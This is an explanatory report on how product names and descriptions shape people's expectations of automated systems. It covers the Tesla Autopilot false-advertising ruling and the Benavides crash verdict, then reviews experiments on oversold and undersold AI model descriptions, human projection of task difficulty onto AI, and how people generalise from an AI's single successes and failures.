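Renaming a system would not remove every misunderstanding. In a second study from 2019, IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos of the dashboard display in a Mercedes-Benz with a similar system. Most struggled to understand what was happening when the car had not detected a vehicle ahead because that vehicle was still out of range, and a short training session did not fix this. Training helped many people notice when lane centering had switched off, though they often could not explain why it had.

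### California's ruling on the names

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, began investigating Tesla's advertising in May 2021. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a sentence on Tesla's website that described a system designed to make short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025.

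California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced on 16 December that the department had adopted the judge's conclusion that both names were misleading and broke state law. The department reasoned that Tesla's advertisements suggested features equivalent to autonomous driving, but the vehicles could not drive autonomously when the advertisements ran and still could not in 2025. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the term "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would take effect.

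Tesla had fought the case by arguing that California's rules restricted "truthful and nonmisleading" speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) reports that the company also said the DMV had known about the two names since 2014 and 2016 and had done nothing, and that Tesla had relied on this "implicit approval". The DMV's delay may affect whether a penalty is fair, but it does not affect what drivers took the words to mean. The free-speech defence also depends on what drivers understood, because it assumes that the words did not mislead them.

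Tesla's lawyers offered two other defences at a hearing in June 2024, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). They said that "capability" referred to what the cars would be able to do after future software updates, and that Tesla had told drivers many times that they must supervise the system. The first argument gives the word an unusual sense, since a buyer who reads that a phone has a waterproof capability does not expect to wait years for it. The second is stronger because a clear warning can correct a misleading name, but the warning works only for drivers who read it and give it more weight than the name.

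After the ruling, Tesla complained that "not one single customer came forward to say there's a problem" (Transport Topics, *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot*). This is weak evidence that nobody misunderstood the names, because people seldom know when they are mistaken, and several customers had sued Tesla over Full Self-Driving by 2023. Still, the DMV's announcement gives no figure for how many buyers misread the names, so the ruling is better evidence about the wording than about buyers' beliefs.

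Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On 17 February 2026, the California DMV confirmed that the company had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Four days earlier, however, Tesla had sued to reverse the DMV's false advertising ruling (Electrek, *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*). It asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to vacate the order, which it called "deeply flawed" (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*).

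### What the Benavides jury decided

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign at 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

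In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and McGee two-thirds. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla owed $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said the plaintiffs' lawyers had invented a story blaming the car even though the driver had accepted responsibility from the start (Michigan Public, 2025).

The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and so made drivers inattentive, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. The jury held Tesla liable for a defective design and inadequate warnings, but it did not find that a particular advertisement had deceived McGee. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom had dismissed a separate claim of negligent misrepresentation in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert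 Motions* (2025). Florida law requires the person who sues to have relied on the false statement, and neither Benavides Leon nor Angulo had done so. The dismissal therefore does not settle whether McGee was misled.

Tesla's marketing still mattered in two ways. To decide whether Tesla had a duty to warn, Bloom asked whether an ordinary consumer would find it obvious that relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was dangerous. She concluded that reasonable people could disagree, partly because the name was potentially confusing and because Musk had said that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. Whether McGee had heard Musk did not matter, because the test concerns a hypothetical reasonable person. *Benavides v. Tesla*, by the defence law firm WSHB, adds that the plaintiffs used the company's public statements as grounds for punitive damages.

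Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief supporting Tesla in July. The Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending that summer.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) states that in 2019 it was well known that a driver using Autopilot had to keep monitoring the car, and it cites sources such as an explainer on the technology site CNET. The IIHS survey from the year before is better evidence, and it only partly supports the claim. Very few drivers thought they could sleep, but almost half thought they could let go of the wheel.

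Other juries have sided with Tesla. InsideEVs' *Tesla Wins First U.S. Jury Trial Involving Fatal Autopilot Crash* describes two such verdicts in California in 2023. Jurors in one case told Reuters they blamed the driver's distraction because Tesla had warned drivers about the system. The other jury considered only whether a manufacturing defect had affected the steering. Verdicts depend on the claims before the jury as well as the facts, so they are a poor measure of how marketing affects drivers in general.

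### From advertisement to crash

The full argument against Tesla's marketing is that a message reaches a driver, who then expects too much of the car, stops watching the road, and crashes as a result. The argument needs good evidence for each of these steps.

It is hard to show that a message reached a particular driver. Bloom's order records no evidence that McGee saw the 2016 film or heard anything Musk had said about his car. He testified that he had probably watched videos online or on Tesla's website, including one of people driving without their hands. The evidence is slightly stronger for Jeremy Banner, who died when his Tesla hit a lorry in Florida in March 2019. DSHR's Blog (2023), quoting the Washington Post, notes that Banner had researched Tesla for years and that the film was on the company's website around the time he bought his car. But this shows only that he could have watched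 it. Tesla has relied on a similar lack of proof in another case, asking a federal appeals court to break up a class action by buyers and arguing that nothing proved all of them had seen the disputed statement on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*.

The evidence on belief is stronger, at least for names and training materials. The IIHS survey and the AAA Foundation experiment both used random assignment, so the wording probably caused the difference in answers. Neither tested the 2016 film. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), also concluded that "Autopilot" was misleading because it "elicits the idea of drivers not being in control". In the Benavides case, however, the plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings conceded that she had no scientific study or data to support her opinion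 that the name confused users.

McGee knew that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that he was responsible for noticing stop signs, but he also thought of it as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes and stop for a parked car. He would have counted as well-informed in Tesla's German survey, since he did not believe that the car could drive itself. He overestimated something narrower, the car's ability to save him when he made a mistake. However, he described this belief after the crash, when he had reason to shift some of the blame.

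The least certain step is whether such a belief causes inattention. People look at their phones in cars without Autopilot, and drivers without it have run the same stop sign. Cummings admitted it would be speculative to say that McGee would have left his phone alone in another car. His record also shows that he ignored the system's warnings, so he relied on Autopilot despite knowing that he was supposed to watch the road. In three months of ownership he had 23 "strikeouts", in which the car shut off Autopilot because he was not paying attention. He often pulled over, put the car into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. He had already had one strikeout on the day of the crash.

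Investigators have put much of the blame on how Tesla monitored drivers. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cited Banner's "overreliance on automation", but also a design that let him disengage from driving. After Huang's crash, it named distraction and the limits of Autopilot as the likely causes, with ineffective monitoring as a contributing factor. NHTSA found that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it but did too little to keep them attentive, and Tesla recalled two million cars in 2023. Cummings thought the recall update would probably have locked McGee out of Autopilot on the day of the crash. If so, better monitoring could have prevented the crash without correcting his expectations.

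The evidence that inattention led to this crash is very strong. Both sides agreed that McGee could have avoided it or made it less severe by doing his part as the driver. He had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which at 62 miles an hour gave him about 11 seconds. The car's contribution remains in dispute. It detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it neither braked nor sounded an alert about them. McGee was pressing the accelerator, and about a minute earlier the dashboard had shown a message that cruise control would not brake while he did so. In its motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped in those circumstances. If that is right, McGee was relying on his car to do something that no car on sale at the time could do.

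## An experiment with overstated and understated model descriptions

The AAA Foundation's experiment showed that two descriptions of the same car could leave drivers with different beliefs about it. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues ran a comparable experiment with language models in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026). They gave people an accurate, overstated or understated description of a model and recorded their opinions of it before and after they worked with it. They conclude that users' opinions of a model depend at least as much on the description as on what the model does.

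### Placebo effects of AI descriptions

A placebo is a sham treatment that helps patients because they expect it to. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, looked for the same effect in software. In the first of two online experiments, participants unscrambled letters into English words. One group heard that a system would make the puzzles easier after wrong answers and harder after right ones. A second group heard that an AI would adjust the difficulty by reading their heart rate and emotions through a webcam. A third group heard that nothing would adjust the difficulty. All three groups got the same 20 puzzles in random order.

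The group that heard about error-based adjustment expected to do better than the third group, and still rated its performance higher after finishing. The webcam story had no significant effect on either rating. But both groups with a sham system agreed more strongly afterwards that the puzzles had adapted well (4.30 and 4.00 on a seven-point scale, against 3.54 for the third group), so 20 puzzles had not been enough to reveal that the systems were fake. In the second experiment, each person tried the puzzles with and without the webcam story, and people rated their performance higher with it. Neither experiment found a significant effect on the number of errors.

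Negative descriptions may be less persuasive than positive ones. In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) told people that an AI would either improve or worsen their results in a letter-recognition task, again with no AI present. Expectations stayed high either way, and did so again in a replication. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) described a chatbot to people as caring, manipulative or neutral (having no motives). According to MIT News, 88% of those who read the caring description believed it, compared with 79% for the neutral description and 44% for the manipulative.

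These descriptions concerned whether an AI would help or what its motives were. Launch pages more often rank a model against its rivals, and Morabito and colleagues tested that kind of description.

### How the experiment worked

Morabito and colleagues recruited 162 people in the United States through Prolific, a platform for paid research. Each person used one of six models dating from early 2024 to August 2025, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Before starting, participants read a landing page with a model's name, release year and knowledge cutoff. The page also showed the model's scores from 1 to 4 for reasoning, speed and creativity, alongside those of other models in the family. The speed score came from the developers' figures. The reasoning and creativity scores came from the model's rank on LMArena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes.

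Some people read a page about a different model from the one they used. Within each family, the researchers paired every model with every page and assigned nine people to each combination. Someone who read the GPT-5 page but used GPT-3.5 was in the Oversold group, and someone who read the GPT-3.5 page but used GPT-5 was in the Undersold group. The Matched group read accurate pages. The three groups of 54 therefore differed in both the models they used and the pages they read.

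| Group | Used the weakest / middle / strongest model | Read the page for the weakest / middle / strongest model |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 36 / 18 / 0 | 0 / 18 / 36 |
| Matched | 18 / 18 / 18 | 18 / 18 / 18 |
| Undersold | 0 / 18 / 36 | 36 / 18 / 0 |

All participants did three tasks in the same order, and the researchers told them that each required at least five minutes. First, they tried to reproduce a target picture as closely as possible. The image generator DALL-E 3 drew every picture, so the assigned model only refined the request. Next, they wrote a convincing, human-sounding message applying for a job selling office furniture. Last, they made up funny phrases whose words began with given letters, such as Y, O, L and D. The best entry in each task earned $10.

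Participants rated the model before and after the session on two standard questionnaires. One covers usefulness and ease of use on a scale from 1 to 5, and the other covers perceived intelligence on a scale from 1 to 7 between pairs of words such as "foolish" and "sensible". Neither measures how often participants expect the model to be right, and the tasks had few right answers to count errors against. The experiment can therefore show that a description changes people's opinions of a model, but not whether they trusted it too much or too little.

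### Ratings before use

Ratings were higher with the Oversold page than with the Undersold page. The effect size in the last column is the difference between the two average ratings, divided by the standard deviation of individual ratings.

| Rating before use | Oversold | Matched | Undersold | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.96 | 0.43 |
| Perceived intelligence (1–7) | 5.46 | 5.33 | 4.79 | 0.66 |

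If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Oversold participant would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen Undersold participant about 62% of the time for usefulness and 68% for intelligence. With no effect, both figures would be 50%.

Most of the gap in perceived intelligence came from underselling. The Undersold group rated its models 0.54 points below the Matched group, while the Oversold group rated its models only 0.13 points above it, a difference that could easily be chance. This seems to conflict with Kloft and colleagues' finding that discouraging descriptions leave expectations unchanged. One possible explanation is that a description can convince people that one AI is worse than another without weakening their belief that AI helps.

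Morabito and colleagues did not correct their p-values for the number of tests. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the description had no effect, and the more comparisons researchers make, the more likely they are to get a small p-value by luck. This study had six comparisons, between three pairs of groups on two scales. A simple correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by six, giving about 0.008. The difference between Oversold and Undersold participants is well below that threshold for intelligence (p = 0.0009) but above it for usefulness (p = 0.029). The researchers argue that an effect seen on both scales is unlikely to be a fluke. The agreement is some evidence against a fluke, but the same people filled in both questionnaires at the same sitting, so the second is not an independent check.

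The paper's description of the procedure puts the first questionnaires before the landing page, which would mean the page could not have affected the answers. This is probably a slip, since the rest of the paper treats those answers as a response to the page, and chance would rarely produce so large a gap in perceived intelligence. Participants had to pass a three-question check on the page's content, so they probably read it more closely than most people read a launch post.

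### Whether the gap survived use

After the three tasks, Undersold participants had raised their ratings and Oversold participants had lowered theirs. Matched participants' ratings fell slightly. Morabito and colleagues conclude that the gap between the groups narrowed but "did not fully close".

This claim is about ratings after use, and the paper contains no direct test of it. The tests in the appendix compare the groups only before use, and the plot of later ratings combines all three groups. The main results show how much each group's ratings changed, but the paper doesn't include each group's final average.

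It does report that ratings fell further the more a page had overstated the model, and rose further the more a page had understated it. This shows that people learned something from use, but it can't show that the page still mattered. Suppose that reading the page for the next model up raises a person's rating by b points before use and by g points after use. Among people who used the same model, a page one step higher then alters the change in rating by

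g − b.

A negative result means that g is smaller than b, so the page's effect shrank. A gap remains only if g is greater than zero. If the effect had disappeared, g would be zero, and the changes would still follow the size of the overstatement.

A direct test might have been inconclusive anyway. If individual ratings varied as much after use as before, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of 54 would be about 0.23 points for usefulness and 0.39 for intelligence. If use had closed half of each original gap, the remaining differences would be about 0.13 and 0.34, both smaller than those margins. The comparison would also be uneven, because most Undersold participants had used the strongest model in their family and most Oversold participants the weakest. A fairer test would compare people who used the same model but saw different pages describing it.

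Kosch and colleagues did compare their groups with each other after use. The group told about error-based adjustment still rated its performance above the group with no adjustment (p = 0.022), and self-ratings fell by a similar amount in all three groups. The effect of a description can therefore outlast a short session. The effect of Morabito's landing pages plausibly did too, but the published results do not establish this, and a single session cannot show whether the effect would last through weeks of use.

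### Expectation-disconfirmation theory

Morabito and colleagues describe a lasting gap as surprising under expectation-disconfirmation theory, which Richard Oliver proposed in 1980 to explain customer satisfaction. According to the theory, people form an expectation of a product, use it, and compare their experience with what they expected. Satisfaction rises if the product meets or beats the expectation and falls if it disappoints. The researchers take this to mean that experience should gradually erase the effect of the first impression.

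Other accounts leave more room for a lasting effect. In the version described in *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2023), a review of how researchers assess chatbots, expectations also affect how well the product seems to perform. *Expectation Confirmation in Information Systems Research* (Brown, Venkatesh and Goyal, 2014) compares six rival models, which make different predictions about Morabito's groups. If only experience counts, people who use the same AI model should end with the same rating. Under assimilation, people shift their judgement towards what they expected, so some of the gap between the groups should remain. Under contrast, they exaggerate the difference between what they expected and what they experienced, so Oversold users should end with the lowest opinion.

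Brown and colleagues surveyed 1,113 people at two points in time and found that a mixture of assimilation and contrast fitted their answers best, meaning that people discount small surprises and exaggerate large ones. A user who read a slightly overstated description might keep a high opinion of the model, while one who read a badly overstated description might think less of it than someone who had read an accurate one. Kosch and colleagues cite a video game experiment with a similar result. Favourable reviews raised players' ratings when the game lived up to them, but players who had read such reviews rated a disappointing game especially harshly.

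The theory matters for the paper's practical advice. Morabito and colleagues warn organisations that overselling a tool may reduce satisfaction later. But if the gap did not close, Oversold users still had the higher opinion at the end, despite mostly using weaker models. Overselling would reduce final ratings only if the gap reversed, and the paper reports no reversal.

### Prompting style and output quality

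The groups also worked differently, most clearly on the task with funny phrases. Oversold participants sent the most messages, with the shortest prompts and the shortest pauses. Undersold participants wrote fewer, longer messages, and more of these treated the model as a collaborator. Oversold participants also submitted phrases closer to the model's wording, with an average similarity of 0.32 (where 1 means identical text), compared with 0.17 for Undersold and 0.15 for Matched participants. This similarity is the experiment's closest measure of reliance, since it shows how much of the model's output people adopted.

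It is less clear that the description caused these differences. Two-thirds of the Oversold group had the weakest model in the family, so their quick, repeated prompts may have been a reaction to poor jokes rather than to the description. The researchers also recorded 17 measures of behaviour on each of three tasks. Of those 51 comparisons, two or three would be expected to fall below p = 0.05 by chance, though the similarity result is stronger (p = 0.001).

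The differences were weak or inconsistent on the first two tasks. Descriptions may matter more when the work is open-ended, or their effect may build up over a session. Varying the task order would have separated these explanations, but the open-ended task always came last.

GPT-5 graded each submission from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and scores rose with the strength of the actual model people had used. Once the researchers controlled for the actual model, its description had no significant effect on scores. The actual model made a significant difference to the job messages and the funny phrases, but not to the images, which DALL-E 3 had generated for everyone.

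These grades are a rough measure. Members of the researchers' laboratory graded a sample of the same work, and their grades correlated only modestly with each other's (0.30 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement) and with GPT-5's (also 0.30). GPT-5 agreed with them more on work made with Claude models (0.48) than with GPT models (0.18, not distinguishable from zero). Inaccurate grading tends to hide differences, so the finding that the real model affected quality is more reliable than the finding that the description did not.

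### Why ratings changed

To find out why people revised their opinions, the researchers compared changes in ratings with three possible explanations. A coefficient of 0.5 means that participants who scored one standard deviation higher on an explanation had rating changes that averaged half a standard deviation higher.

| Possible explanation | Change in usefulness rating | Change in intelligence rating |
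|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Change in the user's own confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The coefficients for quality are not distinguishable from zero. If two people write equally good job messages, but one has read that her model is the best in its family and the other that his is the worst, she is likely to lower her rating and he is likely to raise his. Participants never saw their grades or another model's attempt, so the landing page was one of the few standards they had to judge by.

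Inaccurate grading may also have hidden part of the link with quality. If only 30% of the variation in grades reflected real differences in quality, a true coefficient of 0.20 would appear as

0.20 × √0.30 ≈ 0.11.

If noise in the grades alone had reduced a true coefficient of 0.47 to 0.11, only about 5% of the variation in grades would reflect quality. Poor measurement is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

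The link between met expectations and changed ratings is partly built into the questions, because a participant who reports that a model exceeded her expectations has nearly reported that her opinion of it rose. Morabito and colleagues reply that they asked the two questions at different times and on different scales, and that confidence is a fully independent explanation because it concerns the user. But the confidence questions all mention the chatbot, as in "I was able to create the funniest acronyms using the chatbot". The researchers also did not assign confidence or met expectations at random, so these coefficients don't show what caused the ratings to change.

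Task order may also matter here. Expectations on the last task best predicted the overall change in ratings (0.50 for usefulness and 0.47 for intelligence), and expectations on the job message predicted it least (0.16 and 0.19). The last task may have been freshest in people's minds, because the final questionnaire came straight after it.

### Leaderboards built on users' votes

Morabito and colleagues draw a wider conclusion about leaderboards such as LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which rank models by users' preferences. They argue that if a famous name or a high score raises people's opinion of a model, votes for it partly measure its reputation. Unless researchers hold expectations constant, they argue, such data show how a model compared with what users expected rather than how capable it is.

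The participants' ratings are weak evidence of bias in LMArena's votes, because those votes are blind. Users see two answers to the same prompt and learn which models wrote them only after voting. A launch page therefore cannot bias users towards either answer, and general enthusiasm for AI should raise their opinion of both equally. Participants in the experiment knew the supposed name of their model throughout, used only one model, and never chose between two answers.

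Hiding model names is a sensible precaution with human judges. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that when people and language models rated the logic of comments, source labels biased the people more. But an experienced voter may still recognise a model by its style, and hiding names doesn't remove other preferences that can sway a vote, such as one for long or neatly formatted answers.

The experiment is more relevant to ratings given with the model's name visible, as in customer surveys, app reviews and workplace trials. If a company tries out two assistants and asks staff which they prefer, the answers will partly reflect each product's reputation unless the company hides the names or gives both the same introduction. Blind leaderboards can also shape such ratings indirectly. The reasoning and creativity scores on Morabito's landing pages came from LMArena rankings, so even a ranking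 free of expectation effects can create expectations in people who read it before trying the model.

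## What people infer from a single success or failure

People form expectations of a system from its product description, and once they have seen it work, they also generalise from what it got right or wrong. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of people using commercial AI agents for the first time, found that they based their understanding of an agent on the outcomes they saw rather than on clear cues in the product. People also notice how hard a task looks, and they give some successes and failures much more weight than others. The earlier calculations about a ticket-booking assistant left this out by treating all its tasks as alike.

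### Human projection

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people judge an AI much as they would judge a student. In this account, which they call human projection, people assume that a single level of ability underlies all of a system's results in a field such as mathematics, and that the tasks people find easy or hard are also easy or hard for AI.

If all the results depend on a single level of ability, some are far more informative than others. Suppose a teacher thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak, then sees the student's answer to one problem. The success rates in this example are invented.

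| | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a strong student is right | 98% | 60% |
| Chance that a weak student is right | 80% | 20% |
| Teacher's belief that the student is strong after a right answer | 55% | 75% |
| Teacher's belief that the student is strong after a wrong answer | 9% | 33% |

The weak student is ten times as likely as the strong one to get the easy problem wrong, so a mistake on it is very strong evidence that a student is weak. A right answer is little evidence either way, because most students would get the problem right. This reasoning is sound for students, and most modern school tests estimate ability in a similar way.

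It can go wrong for AI because of the assumption about difficulty, which Dreyfuss and Raux write as

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI.

Here λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection). If an AI's mistakes are unrelated to how hard people find a problem, a wrong answer to an easy problem is no worse a sign than a wrong answer to a hard one. Someone who applied the teacher's reasoning to such a system would arrive at 9% or 33% depending on the problem's difficulty, even though that difficulty carried no information.

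Dreyfuss and Raux take no position on whether judging an AI by what people find difficult is a bias. Most users know little about how a system works, so a person's likely performance is a natural first guess. Starting from that guess also lets them learn quickly, since they can apply one result to many tasks. Whether the shortcut helps depends on how closely the AI's failures follow human difficulty.

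### Expected and actual scores in mathematics

To test the idea, Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international school mathematics test, to adults recruited online. They defined a problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. They also gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for the adults. But it missed about one problem in five at every level of difficulty, including the problems that almost every adult got right. A problem's difficulty for people explained only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results.

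The researchers then asked 911 people to each forecast ChatGPT's results on ten problems, and paid them more for accurate forecasts. Another 222 people forecast the results of a randomly chosen person. Nobody told the participants how difficult the problems were, but they had to try each one themselves, which gave them an idea of its difficulty.

The average forecast for ChatGPT was 80%, almost exactly right. But people expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, when it solved about 80% of both. A survey that asked only for an overall success rate would have missed both the overestimate on easy problems and the underestimate on hard ones.

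People also based their forecasts for ChatGPT partly on how hard a problem was for humans. When the share of adults who failed a problem was 10 percentage points higher, people lowered their forecast for ChatGPT by 3.2 points (a slope of −0.32) and their forecast for a person by 6.5 points (−0.65). The correct slope for ChatGPT was close to zero, while the correct slope for a person was −1 because the researchers measured difficulty by the human failure rate.

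The slope for ChatGPT may have been only half as steep because people only partly believed that human difficulty applied to it. But Dreyfuss and Raux found nearly the same slope (−0.35) in the forecasts of the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people. This suggests that many participants imagined ChatGPT as a person who is very good at mathematics.

In the last part of the experiment, each participant forecast the chance that ChatGPT would solve a very hard problem, saw its answer to a different problem, and then revised the forecast. The researchers varied whether the second problem was easy or hard for people and whether ChatGPT had got it right. The researchers' estimates imply that a success on a hard problem raised the forecast by about 13 percentage points more than a success on an easy one, and that a failure on an easy problem lowered it by about 5 points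 more than a failure on a hard one. This second difference may have been smaller because the forecast always concerned a hard problem, and some people may have thought a failure on an easy one was less relevant.

If people who watch launch videos reason the same way, a company gains by demonstrating a task that is hard for people, such as building a web browser, even if an easier task would better indicate how the system performs in everyday use. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because its participants saw answers to school mathematics problems, not a company's video.

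### Dividing work between people and AI

Human projection can also lead people to divide work badly. In a second experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux assembled two sets of problems from the same test. People got 78% of the easy set right and 23% of the hard set, while the AI got 66% of each. With equal numbers of easy and hard problems, the average score would be 72% if people did the easy ones and the AI did the hard ones, 66% if the AI did them all, 50.5% if people did them all, and 44.5% if the AI did the easy ones and people did the hard ones.

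| Who does the easy problems | Who does the hard problems | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| People | AI | (78 + 66) / 2 = 72% |
| AI | AI | (66 + 66) / 2 = 66% |
| People | People | (78 + 23) / 2 = 50.5% |
| AI | People | (66 + 23) / 2 = 44.5% |

Dreyfuss and Raux model a manager whose best choice is to give an AI only the hard problems. They prove that if she judges how hard a problem is for the AI entirely by how hard it is for people, she will never settle on that choice, however many results she sees. In the model, she ends up giving the AI all of the work or none of it. Suppose she starts by giving it only the hard problems and sees it score 66% where people score 23%. She concludes that the AI is more able than people, expects it to beat them on the easy problems too, and gives it everything. If she had tried it only on the easy problems, she would have seen it do worse than people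 and stopped using it.

To test this, the researchers tried to weaken projection by making the AI look less human. One group worked with "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo whose sample answer appeared as if someone were typing it. The other group had a "black box" with no human features. Participants assigned 60 practice problems, one at a time, to a person or the AI and saw whether each answer was right. They then decided who should do ten problems from each set.

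In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI everything, compared with 15% in the black-box group. After 60 results, most people in both groups chose the best split (55% with Morgan and 73% with the black box), contrary to the prediction for full projection.

These percentages come from only 117 people, so the difference in over-adoption could plausibly be anywhere between 4 and 35 percentage points. An earlier sample of 309 people also showed less over-adoption with the black box, but people did not make the best choice more often. The evidence that a less human appearance improves decisions therefore comes from the smaller sample (p = 0.046). Dreyfuss and Raux thought that many people in the earlier sample had misjudged which set was harder for humans, so they labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" for the later one. The black-box presentation also lowered people's general expectations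 of the AI, but over-adoption was still lower after the researchers adjusted for initial expectations.

The researchers chose success rates that would make over-adoption likely, so the 34% does not estimate how common it is. With those rates, over-trusting the AI lost a participant about one right answer on the final 20 problems, while rejecting it lost about four. The best split of problems between participant and AI would yield 14.4 right answers on average, compared with 13.2 from giving the AI every problem and 10.1 from giving it none.

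### Odd mistakes by a parenting chatbot

Dreyfuss and Raux ran a third experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey finds the closest match to a parent's question in a stock of existing questions and shows the staff-checked answer to that match, rather than composing its own reply. When it fails, it usually gives sound advice about something the parent did not ask.

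The researchers searched real conversations for cases in which two parents asked the same question in different words and both got useless answers. When parents asked which car seat to buy, for example, one answer explained where in the car to install the seat, and the other discussed brands of baby food. Other parents rated the answers in each pair as equally useless, but thought a reasonable person was much more likely to misunderstand the question in the first way than in the second.

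The experiment used five such pairs. Each of 905 current or expecting parents read three conversations with useful answers, followed by two with useless ones. The useless answers were understandable mistakes for one group and odd mistakes for the other. Odd mistakes reduced the parents' estimate of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than understandable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. At the end, the parents chose between a link to Dewey and a link to a list of parenting articles.

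| | Understandable mistakes | Odd mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the link to Dewey | 49% | 39% |
| Used Dewey within three weeks | 3.3% | 1.3% |

The difference in links is the stronger result (p = 0.005). The difference in later use comes from about 15 people in one group and 6 in the other.

Dreyfuss and Raux interpret this as under-trust. An employee who answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food would probably be confused about many other things. The same mistake by the chatbot Dewey shows only that it judges similarity between texts differently from a person, and users rated a large majority of its answers as very useful. The two groups saw equally useless answers from Dewey, so their average expectations could not both be right.

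The main results don't fully establish that parents under-trusted Dewey, because they compare the groups with each other rather than with Dewey's real success rate. The parents who turned Dewey down may not have lost much, since the list had more than 500 good articles. But the experiment does show that an absurd mistake can drive away more users than an ordinary mistake that is equally unhelpful. This matters for published failures because people are more likely to share the absurd ones.

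### The human generalization function

Dreyfuss and Raux used only mathematics problems. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise across many subjects. They define the human generalization function, b(x | x′, f), as a person's belief, after seeing model f answer question x′, that it will answer question x correctly.

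The researchers collected 18,972 judgements on pairs of questions from 79 benchmark tasks, in subjects including law, chemistry and logic. Respondents first estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer one question correctly. They then saw the model's answer to another question and could change their estimate. For most pairs chosen at random, people kept their original estimate. The researchers therefore steered later rounds towards pairs likely to change people's estimates, so the full dataset overstates how often people generalise.

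Vafa and colleagues then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would change their estimates. It predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, it predicted that people who saw a model fail a basic question about colour would lose confidence in its answer to a complex chemistry question, but that a right answer about colour would make little difference. This fits human projection, as does one respondent's explanation for a change of mind: "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

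These habits can make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model A can do nothing else. Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is more elementary. Model B dominates Model A, meaning it correctly answers every question that A does. Suppose a user has 100 questions: 50 in arithmetic, 40 in single-variable calculus and 10 in multivariable calculus.

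| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| What the user concludes after trying it | It can do arithmetic only | It can do all mathematics |
| Questions she gives it | 50 | 100 |
| Right answers | 50 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy on the questions she gives it | 100% | 60% |

By switching from A to B, the user gains 10 right answers and 40 wrong ones. She is worse off if a wrong answer does her more than a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. If she knew where B's gap was, she would give B only the 60 questions outside it and get 60 right answers. The economic theory paper *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) likewise argues that a model can be very good on average and still hard to use productively if people cannot tell where it is reliable.

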